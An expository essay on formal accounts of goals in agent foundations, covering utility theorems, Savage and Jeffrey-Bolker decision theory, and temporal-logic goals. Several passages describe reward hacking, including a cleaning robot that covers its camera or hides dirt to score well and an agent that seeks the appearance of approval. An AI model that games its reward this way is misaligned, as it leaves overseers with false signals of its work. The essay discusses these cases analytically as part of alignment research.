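# What kind of object a goal is: formal accounts of goals in agent foundations

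## What it means to ask for the type of a goal

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of which parts an agent needs to pursue something and how those parts fit together. It borrows from decision theory, logic, economics and computer science. Much of the recent work comes from people who worry about whether AI systems will pursue what their makers intend, though most of the concepts are older. A basic question in the field is what kind of mathematical object a goal is. Economists usually answer with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. In classical AI planning, a goal is a logical condition on states of the world. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical feedback, it is a stream of rewards to add up. One school of theoretical neuroscience writes it as a probability distribution.

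### The question

Programmers describe what kind of object a function is by its *type signature*, which specifies the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which do different things but both take a real number and return a real number, so both have the signature $\mathbb{R}\to\mathbb{R}$. A test for whether a whole number is even has the signature $\mathbb{Z}\to\{\text{true},\text{false}\}$. A signature reveals little about what a function does, but it determines what the function can respond to and which other functions it can be combined with.

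John Wentworth asked the same question about agents in *Selection Theorems* (2021), and about goals in particular: "what kind-of-thing is a 'goal'?" The essay mainly proposes a search for theorems about which kinds of agent selection will favour. To state the proposal, Wentworth had to say what an agent's type signature would be, and split it into three parts. *Representation* is the data structure that stands for the agent and its components. *Interfaces* are the inputs and outputs that pass between components, and between them and the environment. *Embedding* is the relation between this structure and the physical or computational system that implements it. Asking for the type of a goal therefore means asking what object it is, what its inputs and outputs are, and where in that system, if anywhere, it is found.

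Wentworth reads the classical results that link coherent betting to utility as giving one full set of answers about the type of a goal. The representation is a utility function together with a probability distribution, and both take as inputs "bet outcomes" that the environment specifies in advance. The embedding requirement is very weak, since the agent's behaviour need only match the choices implied by the utility function and the probabilities. Wentworth doubts that this is right for real agents, partly because theorists who agree on utility functions disagree about their inputs, which may be bet outcomes, states of the world or whole sequences of states. Human goals seem instead to concern quantities inside people's own models of the world.

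The type of a goal can determine whether an agent works. *Understanding Selection Theorems* describes a mopping robot that prefers a polished floor when the floor is bare and a bare floor when it is polished, so it applies and strips polish forever. Its goal can be written as a function $S\to S$ from the room's current state to a preferred next state, and a function of this type can contain loops. Suppose the robot's goal instead has type $S\to\mathbb{R}$, which gives each state a score, and the robot acts to raise that score. It cannot get stuck in this way, because a polished floor cannot score both higher and lower than a bare one.

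### The agent, its surroundings and its model of them

Most formal accounts share one model of how an agent acts. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents a version in which time runs in steps. At step $t$ the world is in a *state* $s_t$, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an *observation* $o_t$, a noisy and partial report of the state, and takes an *action* $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. The *history* $h_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far. A *trajectory* $\tau$ also includes the hidden states. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid h)$ is a rule, possibly random, that gives the next action from the history.

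The agent's *world model* is its account of which states exist, how they change under its actions and what it would observe in them. Formally it consists of a starting distribution $P(s_1)$, an observation rule $P(o\mid s)$ and a transition rule $T(s'\mid s,a)$. Together with a policy, it assigns a probability to every trajectory of $N$ steps:

$$Q_\pi(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(o_t\mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\prod_{t=1}^{N-1}T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

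This multiplies the probabilities of where the world starts, what the agent sees there, what it does in response, and where that leads. The result describes the futures the agent expects, and its expectations can be wrong. In Levine's example, a pizza drone with a harmless goal sets the pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a world model that the agent infers but never observes directly. Examples are the state $s_t$ and, in most people's models of their friends, a friend's mood.

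The picture draws a sharp line between agent and environment. Most of the theory accepts this simplification, although no such line exists in nature, where an agent is made of the same matter as everything else. More importantly here, the formula contains no goal. A theorist has to add one and can do so in many places.

### Preferences and utilities

The simplest addition is a *preference relation*, written $A\succsim B$ when the agent weakly prefers $A$ to $B$, meaning that it considers $A$ at least as good as $B$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives strict preference and indifference from this relation. The agent strictly prefers $A$ to $B$ if $A\succsim B$ holds and $B\succsim A$ does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold. The relation is *complete* if, for every two options $A$ and $B$, at least one of $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim A$ holds.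 It is *transitive* if $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$ together imply $A\succsim C$. Completeness is a substantive requirement, because someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

A *utility function* $u:X\to\mathbb{R}$ assigns a real number to each thing in some set $X$, and the agent uses it by taking expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. It therefore contains more information than a ranking. If one agent gives three outcomes the utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.9 and 0, both rank the outcomes the same way. But if each can choose between the middle outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst, which has an expected utility of 0.5, the first agent is indifferent and the second prefers the middle outcome.

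Neither definition specifies what belongs in $X$, the *domain* of the goal. Most philosophers use propositions, while economists commonly use bundles of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter. This suggests that the domain should contain results rather than goods.

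According to Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a reward of 7 means nothing on its own and gets its meaning from the preferences that the whole assignment of numbers represents. They therefore separate a goal's *syntax*, the form in which an agent holds it, from its *semantics*, the preference it refers to. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in syntax but are close in semantics, yet it is easier to start a plan from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid. Abel and Ho suspect that every account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. If so, two theorists who propose different objects for the same preferences may agree about what the agent prefers and disagree only about the form in which it holds the goal. Whether that disagreement has substance depends on whether the agent has an internal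 form of the goal that the theorists could be right or wrong about.

### Explicit and attributed goals

Some systems contain their goals. A chess program may score positions with an evaluation function and search for moves that lead to high scores, and an engineer can find that function in the code. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems like this, which search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system has such an objective depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

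Other goals are attributions, which an observer makes when a system behaves as if it had the goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for whatever a perfect procedure for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. But every deterministic policy maximises some utility function. To see this, let $u(h,a)=1$ if $a$ is the action that the policy takes after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The same construction works even for a brick. The existence of a utility function that fits is therefore no evidence that a system has a goal. An attribution has to meet some further standard, usually that the goal be simpler than a list of the behaviour it explains.

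Simplicity often fails to pick out a single type. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which tries to classify goals by what they are about, gives the example of a thermostat. Its goal could concern the temperature of the room, the reading on its sensor, its own internal state, or a pairing of internal states with switching actions. Descriptions in terms of readings and internal states are equally simple, since the two correspond one to one. Changing the surroundings can help rule out candidates. Levine imagines wiring the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It then chills the room, calling for more cooling whenever the temperature drops, which counts against the idea that it pursues a warm room in any robust sense. Psychologists run a similar test on animals, described by Abel and Ho, in which they move the water in a maze. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot,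 they take that as a sign of a goal, and if it keeps going there, as a sign of habit.

Economists have had this argument about preferences for most of a century. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend "mentalism", the view that preferences are real states of the agent, against "behaviourism", the view that they merely redescribe behaviour. Their opponents hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List answer that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. The evidence available to a science also changes as instruments improve.

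Whether behaviourism or mentalism is right matters a lot for the type of a goal. If a goal about observations and a goal about world states always yield the same choices, they are one goal in two notations under behaviourism, but under mentalism they may differ, and someone could find out which one the system has. Mentalism looks stronger for software, because engineers can inspect and alter the internals and have no reason to study only the system's choices.

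Inspecting a system for its goal may still be hard. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the problem of how finely to specify a goal. Does a mouse that heads for cheese want this piece, any piece, or just an end to hunger? Would it still go if it could eat only tomorrow? They argue that probing a system's internals faces this problem as much as watching its behaviour does, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The problem is most severe where no one wrote the goal down. If a system demonstrably holds a scoring function and searches with it, that function determines which cheeses count. The question is open enough for language models that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses both behavioural and internal evidence, and judges an agent's behaviour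 against its internal beliefs as well as against the facts.

There may also be no type to find. In a review of Wentworth's essay, the commenter DragonGod doubted that "agent" is the right category for every powerful system, and gave language models that have only been pretrained as a counterexample.

### A robot in a dirty room

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward when its environment is free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something opaque. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a small simulated robot on a cheap sensor's score, and it learned to hide dirt and delivered none to the bin. A simplified version of the office robot example is enough to tell the proposed types apart.

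The room starts dirty, with the robot's camera uncovered. The robot makes one move and then receives one more camera report, either "dirt" or "no dirt". A covered camera shows a black image, which counts as "no dirt". The robot has an accurate world model, which includes everything in this table.

| Move | Floor afterwards | Camera report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean with probability 0.8, dirty with probability 0.2 | "no dirt" with probability 0.8, "dirt" with probability 0.2 |
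| Cover the camera | dirty | "no dirt" |
| Wait | dirty | "dirt" |

This robot's goal could be about any of the things listed in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which are states of the environment, observations, actions, the agent's internal states and the agent's own decision rule. It could also be about trajectories or propositions, which other traditions use.

| Domain of the goal | Something the goal might rate highly |
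|---|---|
| World states | The floor is clean |
| Observations | The camera reports "no dirt" |
| Actions | The robot goes through the motions of cleaning, whatever comes of it |
| Internal states | The robot is confident that the floor is clean |
| Trajectories | The floor becomes clean and the camera stays uncovered throughout |
| Propositions | "Nobody who comes in today will find dirt" |
| Policies | The robot follows the rule "clean whenever dirt is in view" |

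People would ordinarily describe most of these as "wanting a clean room". The robot has access to the floor only through its world model, where the floor's condition is a latent variable, so in practice the first row's goal about the floor is a goal about that variable.

The output can vary too. A goal might return a number for each item, a yes or no, or a comparison between two items. In the neuroscientific tradition that Levine describes, the goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. An animal with such a goal might assign nearly all the probability to feeling warm. Feeling cold is then improbable, so the animal acts to make its observations probable again, for instance by finding shelter. Some goals return another goal. For example, if a robot watches its owner and adopts the owner's apparent preferences, its goal is a function from observations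 to utility functions.

### What the answer decides

The type of a goal limits what a designer can specify. If the robot's goal is a function of the camera report alone, then a report of "no dirt" gets the same number whether the floor is clean or the lens is covered, and changing the numbers can't separate the two cases. To specify a goal about the floor, the designer has to change the function's domain. This requires a world model with a variable for the floor, and some way to identify that variable.

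The type also limits what an observer can infer. Suppose a robot of unknown design covers its camera. It may have a goal about camera reports and an accurate world model, or a goal about the floor and a false belief that covering the camera removes dirt. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot settle such cases because many combinations of world model and goal produce the same behaviour. Anyone who tries to learn human values from human conduct faces the same problem. Wentworth considers this the main bottleneck in deciding what AI should pursue: "we don't even understand what kind-of-thing we're trying to align AI with."

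In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, Charlie Steiner objected that the question need not have a single answer. We can model people as having propositional beliefs for one purpose and probabilistic beliefs for another, so he suggested choosing whatever form suits the application. Wentworth replied that the system may not fit the form we choose. If a model's probabilities cluster around two distant values, for example, a single best estimate will mislead, however convenient it is. The reply seems right, but it shows only that some forms fit badly, and several others could still fit well enough.

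Finally, a goal's type determines what someone can edit to change it. Two robots might both clean whenever they see dirt. One stores a scoring function for floors and plans with it, so an engineer who wants it to wax the floors instead can replace that function without changing the world model. The other runs on a fixed table of responses. It has a goal only in the sense that observers attribute one to it, so the engineer has no separate part to replace and must rewrite the table entry by entry.

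Retraining on behaviour does not avoid the problem, since a system can earn the same reward with goals of different types. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of an overseer who rewards an agent for behaving in ways the overseer approves of. An agent that values behaving in those ways would earn the same rewards as one that values creating situations in which its actions win approval. To train for one goal over the other, the overseer would have to reward what the agent values internally, which requires tools for reading those values.

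## Utility over outcomes, acts and propositions, since 1944

Decision theorists have studied the idea that a goal is a utility function for longer than anyone else. Early in the twentieth century, many economists doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the challenge from Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists", who accepted only people's choices as evidence. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals only a ranking, and many assignments of numbers fit that ranking. The gamble with the highest expected utility can differ between these assignments, so telling an agent to maximise expected utility makes no sense unless there is some reason to choose one assignment over the others.

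Three theories were responses to the ordinalists. Each derives numbers from preferences, but they assign those numbers to different kinds of object, so a goal has a different type in each.

### Outcomes and lotteries

In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern attached utilities to outcomes. To get more than a ranking out of an agent, they looked at its preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Levine gives a modern statement of their theorem for a finite set of outcomes $\Omega$. Write $L\succ M$ for strict preference. The theorem has four axioms. The agent's preferences between lotteries must be complete and transitive, and for all lotteries $L$, $M$ and $N$ they must also satisfy:

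- Continuity: if $L\succ M\succ N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$, and some other mixture of them is worse than $M$.
- Independence: $L\succsim M$ exactly when $pL+(1-p)N\succsim pM+(1-p)N$, for every probability $p>0$.

If they do, there is a function $u:\Omega\to\mathbb{R}$ such that

$$L\succsim M\iff\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_{\omega\in\Omega}M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

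and $u$ is unique except that $au+b$ serves equally well for any $a>0$ and any $b$. (Philosophers dispute whether rationality demands completeness, but the theorem needs it.) The textbook lists a fifth axiom, that the agent doesn't care whether a prize comes from one lottery or from a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries. Levine's version doesn't need it, because a probability distribution over outcomes keeps no record of how many draws produced it.

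The theorem gives a way to measure utilities. Suppose the cleaning robot prefers a mopped floor to a swept one and a swept floor to a dirty one. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, so we set $u(\text{mopped})=1$ and $u(\text{dirty})=0$. We then offer the robot a choice between a swept floor for certain and a lottery that gives a mopped floor with probability $p$ and a dirty one otherwise, and vary $p$ until the robot is indifferent. If it is indifferent at $p=0.7$, then $u(\text{swept})=0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7$.

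The method also assigns utilities to outcomes outside the range of the two fixed points. If the robot is indifferent between a mopped floor for certain and an even chance of a polished or a dirty one, the polished floor has utility 2. But the method fails for a robot that prefers a mopped floor to a swept one but won't give up a swept floor for a chance of a mopped one if there is any risk, however small, of a dirty one. This robot is never indifferent between a swept floor and a gamble on mopped or dirty, so its preferences violate continuity.

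Under the uniqueness clause, utility has an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying the robot's utilities by 20 and adding 5 gives the dirty, swept and mopped floors utilities of 5, 19 and 25, and changes none of the robot's choices. It is therefore meaningless to ask whether the robot values one floor twice as much as another. Ratios of utility differences are meaningful because they are the same on both scales. The step from dirty to swept is always 7/3 the size of the step from swept to mopped.

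Von Neumann and Morgenstern's goal therefore has the type $\Omega\to\mathbb{R}$, but this leaves open what counts as an outcome. *Utility*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of Emily, who refuses to pay £70 for a concert ticket, buys one from a neighbour for £50, and then refuses to sell it for £70. Her choices look inconsistent if the outcomes are just tickets and sums of money, but they are consistent if giving up a ticket after making plans for the evening is a different outcome from never having had one. The axioms constrain an agent only once the outcomes are defined.

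### Acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as known, as in a casino, but an agent usually has to form its own. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from a single ranking.

Savage's theory has *states* of the world, about which the person is uncertain, and *consequences*, which he defines as "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a function from states to consequences. In the book's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth.

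| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If the sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, one more saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, one more saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Each row is one act. With $S$ for the set of states and $C$ for the set of consequences, the agent's preferences rank functions $f:S\to C$. As Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, summarise the result, preferences that satisfy Savage's postulates determine a probability distribution $P$ over states and a utility $u$ on consequences, such that

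$$f\succsim g\iff\sum_{s\in S}P(s)\,u(f(s))\ \ge\ \sum_{s\in S}P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum. The goal is $u:C\to\mathbb{R}$. Belief and goal have different domains, and the agent has preferences over the functions that connect those domains.

One preference ranking can yield both probabilities and utilities because some comparisons depend only on belief. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains Savage's test for whether an agent considers two events equally likely. The agent compares a bet that attaches a good prize to the first event and a bad one to the second with a bet that swaps the prizes. If it is indifferent between the bets, it considers the events equally likely. An event that it considers as likely as not can then serve as a fair coin for calibrating utilities, and known utilities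 can be used to measure further beliefs. Frank Ramsey had already described a method of this kind in 1926. Suppose the robot is indifferent between a swept floor for certain and an act that leaves the floor mopped if its battery lasts and dirty if it doesn't. With the utilities from before, solving the calibration equation for probability instead of utility gives the robot's probability that the battery lasts as $(0.7-0)/(1-0)=0.7$.

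*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's probabilities are unique only given the convention that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state. Suppose somebody thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely but cares twice as much about what happens to them in the rain. They will choose between acts exactly as somebody would who cares equally in all weathers and gives rain a probability of 2/3. Under the convention, Savage's theorem assigns both people a probability of 2/3 for rain. This is wrong for the first person, but no choice between acts could reveal the error.

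The theory also requires an agent to have preferences over every function from states to consequences, including absurd ones. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent must rank this act against all the others, even if it is certain that such an act is impossible.

It is also hard to say where consequences stop. Savage treats a whole plan as a single act, but concedes that choosing one plan for an entire life, with every contingency in view, would be "utterly ridiculous". People have to confine themselves to artificially small worlds, and Savage could not formulate criteria for selecting them. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. But as Broome points out, a swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown. The swim is therefore itself a gamble,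 and how much the agent wants it depends on how likely it thinks these outcomes are.

### Propositions

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) dropped the division into states, acts and consequences. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's beliefs and desires are both about propositions, including propositions about what the agent itself will do. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, supplied the theorem that derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. *Utility* argues that propositions suit ordinary desires too. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and would not be satisfied by a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe.

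The theory has one main rule. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, then

$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,V(A)+P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Suppose a picnic has probability 0.2 of being in Alder Park, which you value at 10, and probability 0.3 of being in Buckeye Park, which you value at 5. Otherwise it will be somewhere else. The news that it will be in one of these two parks is worth $(0.2\times10+0.3\times5)/(0.2+0.3)=7$. This is an average weighted by probability, and it is nearer to 5 because Buckeye is more likely. Hearing that the picnic is in one of two equally good parks is no better than hearing which one, so values are averaged rather than added. Dividing by the total probability of the two parks keeps a proposition from looking unimportant just because it is unlikely.

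A goal of this type gives a value to every proposition the agent has beliefs about. Suppose the cleaning robot values a clean floor at 1 and a dirty one at 0, and cares about nothing else. Before deciding, it expects to clean with probability 0.5, cover its camera with probability 0.3 and wait with probability 0.2. Cleaning works 80 per cent of the time, so there is a 0.4 probability that the report is "no dirt" and the floor is clean. There is a 0.3 probability that the report is "no dirt" because the camera is covered, and the floor is dirty. The value of "no dirt" is the probability that the floor is clean given that report, which is $0.4/0.7$, or about 0.57. The report "dirt" has value 0. Once the robot learns that it has covered the camera, the value of "no dirt" drops to 0, although its goal has not changed. *Utility* distinguishes basic desires, which don't depend on beliefs, from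 derived ones, which do. An observer who finds that a system values a proposition highly still has to work out whether that desire is basic or derived.

Bolker's version has no basic outcomes, because it assumes that every proposition divides into more specific ones, as the swim divides into swims with and without cramp. The agent therefore never evaluates a complete description of the world. Broome concludes that no proposition has a utility independent of the agent's beliefs, which seems too strong. If an agent cares only about whether it is in pain, "I am free of pain" has the same value whatever the agent believes about the more specific propositions it divides into.

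Because propositions already have probabilities, the axioms can be weaker than independence. The averaging axiom requires only that "$A$ or $B$" fall between $A$ and $B$ in the ranking. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains that averaging alone allows rankings that no pair of $P$ and $V$ could generate. The missing condition, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two incompatible, equally valued propositions are equally probable. The test joins each of them by "or" to a third proposition, incompatible with both, and checks whether the results are equally valued. Suppose the two propositions have value 5, and the third has value 10 and probability 0.2. If both originals have probability 0.3, both combinations have value 7. If one instead has probability 0.1, its combination has value of about 8.3. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third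 proposition is used.

The price is a much weaker uniqueness clause. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves only the unit and the zero of utility open. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory the same preferences also fit

$$V'=\frac{aV+b}{cV+d},\qquad P'(A)=P(A)\,\bigl(c\,V(A)+d\bigr),$$

for any constants with $ad-bc>0$ that keep the new probabilities positive and make them sum to 1. So the probabilities can change as well. Consider a robot that gives "the floor is clean" probability 0.5 and value 1, and "the floor is dirty" probability 0.5 and value −1, and cares about nothing else. Put $a=d=1$, $b=0$ and $c=0.5$. A clean floor now has probability 0.75 and value 2/3, and a dirty one has probability 0.25 and value −2. Every proposition keeps its place in the ranking. Someone who knew all of this robot's preferences could not tell whether it expects a clean floor half the time or three-quarters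 of the time.

Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, attributes the lack of unique probabilities and utilities in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to the preferences it leaves out. Other theories determine these numbers using preferences between gambles that the agent may believe impossible. *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* counts this difference in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory's favour, because an agent needs preferences only in light of its current beliefs, and real agents do seem to have some leeway between what they believe and what they value. The probabilities become unique if $V$ is unbounded both above and below.

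Decision theorists also object that the theory rates an act by the news it brings. Broome uses a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. If both act nice they get 5 each, if both act nasty they get 1 each, and if only one acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each twin thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to make the same choice. Then "I act nice" is worth $0.9\times5=4.5$ and "I act nasty" is worth $0.9\times1+0.1\times7=1.6$. But neither twin's act influences the other's, and acting nasty gets a twin more whatever the other does. Broome agrees with most people that a selfish twin should act nasty, but still defends the theory as an account of value, because learning that one was going to act nice would be good news. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly distinguishes a framework for beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing, and notes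 that causal rules also fit the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. Two agents could therefore have the same goal, written as the same function on propositions, and act differently.

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend the framework from agents that revise only their beliefs to agents that also refine their values, and prove a counterpart of the classical theorem on the value of information.

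### What "as if" means

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker all derive a utility function from an agent's preferences. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves *as if* it were maximising the expectation of that function, but it need not store the function or calculate with it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has to add the premise that the function in the theorem is the agent's true utility function in order to argue that rational agents evaluate lotteries by expected utility.

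Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, reject the assumption that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires a representation theorem assigns to it. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it is still a machine. Or suppose that Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximiser, and that his beliefs and desires are suddenly replaced by Moriarty's while his preferences stay the same. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, even though he no longer has them.

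Something must connect the functions in the theorem to the agent's mind, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that every candidate fails. The first is the empirical claim that people maximise expected utility. But many people will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries and won't do it to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, and laboratory experiments find systematic violations too. A weaker claim is that the theory is approximately true, but rivals such as cumulative prospect theory predict choices better. An even weaker claim is that the functions would accurately describe the minds of people who satisfied the axioms. Nobody has evidence about such people, who might arrive at the same preferences in some other way. Finally, one can define "utility" as whatever function the theorem returns. Then anyone who has utilities maximises them by definition, and the advice to do so is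 empty.

The same gap weakens the argument that people *ought* to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. His behaviour might still fit the axioms perfectly, since a puritan who preferred not to drink could act the same way. If rationality requires only that some utility function fit his behaviour, Jones has done nothing irrational.

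Even the preferences are hard to observe. To compare peace in Syria with the ability to play the piano, an experimenter would have to offer a gamble between them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that anyone who took such an offer seriously would learn that one of the two would come about, so the measurement would change the beliefs on which the preference depends.

The objection succeeds against inferring a goal's internal form from a theorem, but it is weaker against other uses of the axioms. Savage wanted them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency", and reported that finding a cycle in his own preferences made him uncomfortable, much as finding a contradiction in his beliefs would. He could repair the cycle without supposing that he had a utility function in his head.

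### Utility without complete worlds

Work on AI often combines these theories and treats an agent's goal as a program that takes in a complete world and returns a number. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) calls this view "reductive utility" and attributes three tenets to it: a world is a full physical configuration of the universe, utility is a function of worlds, and that function is computable, meaning that some program can approximate it to any accuracy. If people care about beauty, for example, the utility function has to detect beauty from descriptions of quarks. The computability requirement seems harmless because it is hard to see how an agent could use a goal it can't compute.

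Requiring a utility function to be computable rules out some simple goals, though. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pushing a button on any day it likes, and −10 if it never does. A world can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and 0 on every other day. Suppose also that a program could compute the utility to within 1. Given all zeros, it would have to stop and output roughly −10 after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. Given a thousand zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and give the same output, but the correct utility is 10. So no such program exists. A computable utility function has to be continuous, meaning that sufficiently remote differences between worlds change the utility only slightly.

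A designer could restore continuity by making the reward for pushing shrink towards the payoff for never pushing as the days go by. But that is a different goal, because an agent that has it minds delay. Demski thinks an agent might legitimately have the original preference, and proposes to keep it by using the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, in which the agent evaluates events and never has to evaluate a whole world. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to never pushing, 1/4 to pushing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. At the start its situation is worth $0.5\times10-0.5\times10=0$. After three days without a push, the probability that it ever pushes has fallen to 1/9, and the value is about −7.8. Every step is easy to compute, although the utility function on worlds is not. Demski offers this only as an example of coherent updating with a discontinuous goal, not as a solution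 to the puzzle of endless postponement.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematics of agents, replied in a review of the essay that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve the problems it is meant for. Kosoy agrees that it is a mistake to tie goals to the vocabulary of current physics, because an agent's theory of physics may change. But in Kosoy's view, assigning numbers to propositions is at best the start of a solution. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their values, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. It could also keep utility functions, as Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, does.

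Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable goals, and thinks theorists should first understand the computable ones. The review also shows that Demski's example depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose that coin flips at the beginning of time determine a random computer program, and that the button gets pushed on day $n$ exactly when this program halts after $n$ steps. The probability of any finite sequence of days is easy to compute. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, $\Omega_U$, and no program can compute it. The value of the agent's situation at the start, $20\,\Omega_U-10$, is therefore also uncomputable, even though the goal is defined on events instead of worlds.

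Demski would rather build on *logical induction*, a method for assigning provisional probabilities to statements that one can't yet prove or refute. It requires only that no efficient betting strategy can profit without limit from the agent's estimates. Such an agent always has an estimate to use, but the method doesn't guarantee that its estimates converge to the truth about uncomputable matters. Demski acknowledges that if delay brings some benefit, the agent might keep believing that it will eventually push the button, yet never push it.

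In a later comment, Demski said that the essay had set up a "false dichotomy" to make separate points at once. Agents can have beliefs about events without having beliefs about complete worlds, and the same is true of goals. Neither point depends on computability, so Kosoy's example doesn't affect either, but it does refute the idea that an agent can always compute a goal about events.

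## Goals as logical conditions and reward signals, since 1990

Decision theorists usually study an agent that compares a few options and picks one. Engineers who build agents that act for hours need a goal that a program can evaluate as events unfold. They have mostly used logical conditions that the program can check, which come from planning, and rewards that it can add up, which come from reinforcement learning.

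### Conditions on states and runs

The simplest logical goal is a test on states, of type $S\to\{\text{true},\text{false}\}$. A classical planner looks for a sequence of actions leading to a state that passes the test. Such a goal puts no limits on what happens along the way. Designers of *belief-desire-intention* agents, which store beliefs, desires and intentions as separate pieces of data, often need such limits. They distinguish *achievement goals*, which require something to become true, from *maintenance goals*, which require something to stay true.

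Linear temporal logic can express both. Its formulas describe a *run*, the sequence of states that the world goes through, and combine facts about single states using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. In 2026, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, used a version for finite runs, with these main operators:

- $\bigcirc\varphi$: there is a next step, and $\varphi$ holds there.
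- $\Diamond\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\Box\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$: $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step until then.

The office robot's goal could be $\Diamond\text{clean}\wedge\Box\text{uncovered}$, meaning that the floor is clean at some point and the camera stays uncovered throughout. A formula can also require events to happen in a certain order. For example, a robot satisfies $\Diamond(\text{coffee}\wedge\bigcirc\Diamond\text{office})$ if it goes to the coffee machine and later to the office. A goal of this type is a function that assigns true or false to each run.

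De Giacomo and colleagues count a goal as achieved once some finite prefix of the run satisfies the formula. So $\Box\text{uncovered}$ on its own is achieved immediately, because the camera starts uncovered. A maintenance goal makes a difference only when the designer combines it with an endpoint, as in the robot's goal above.

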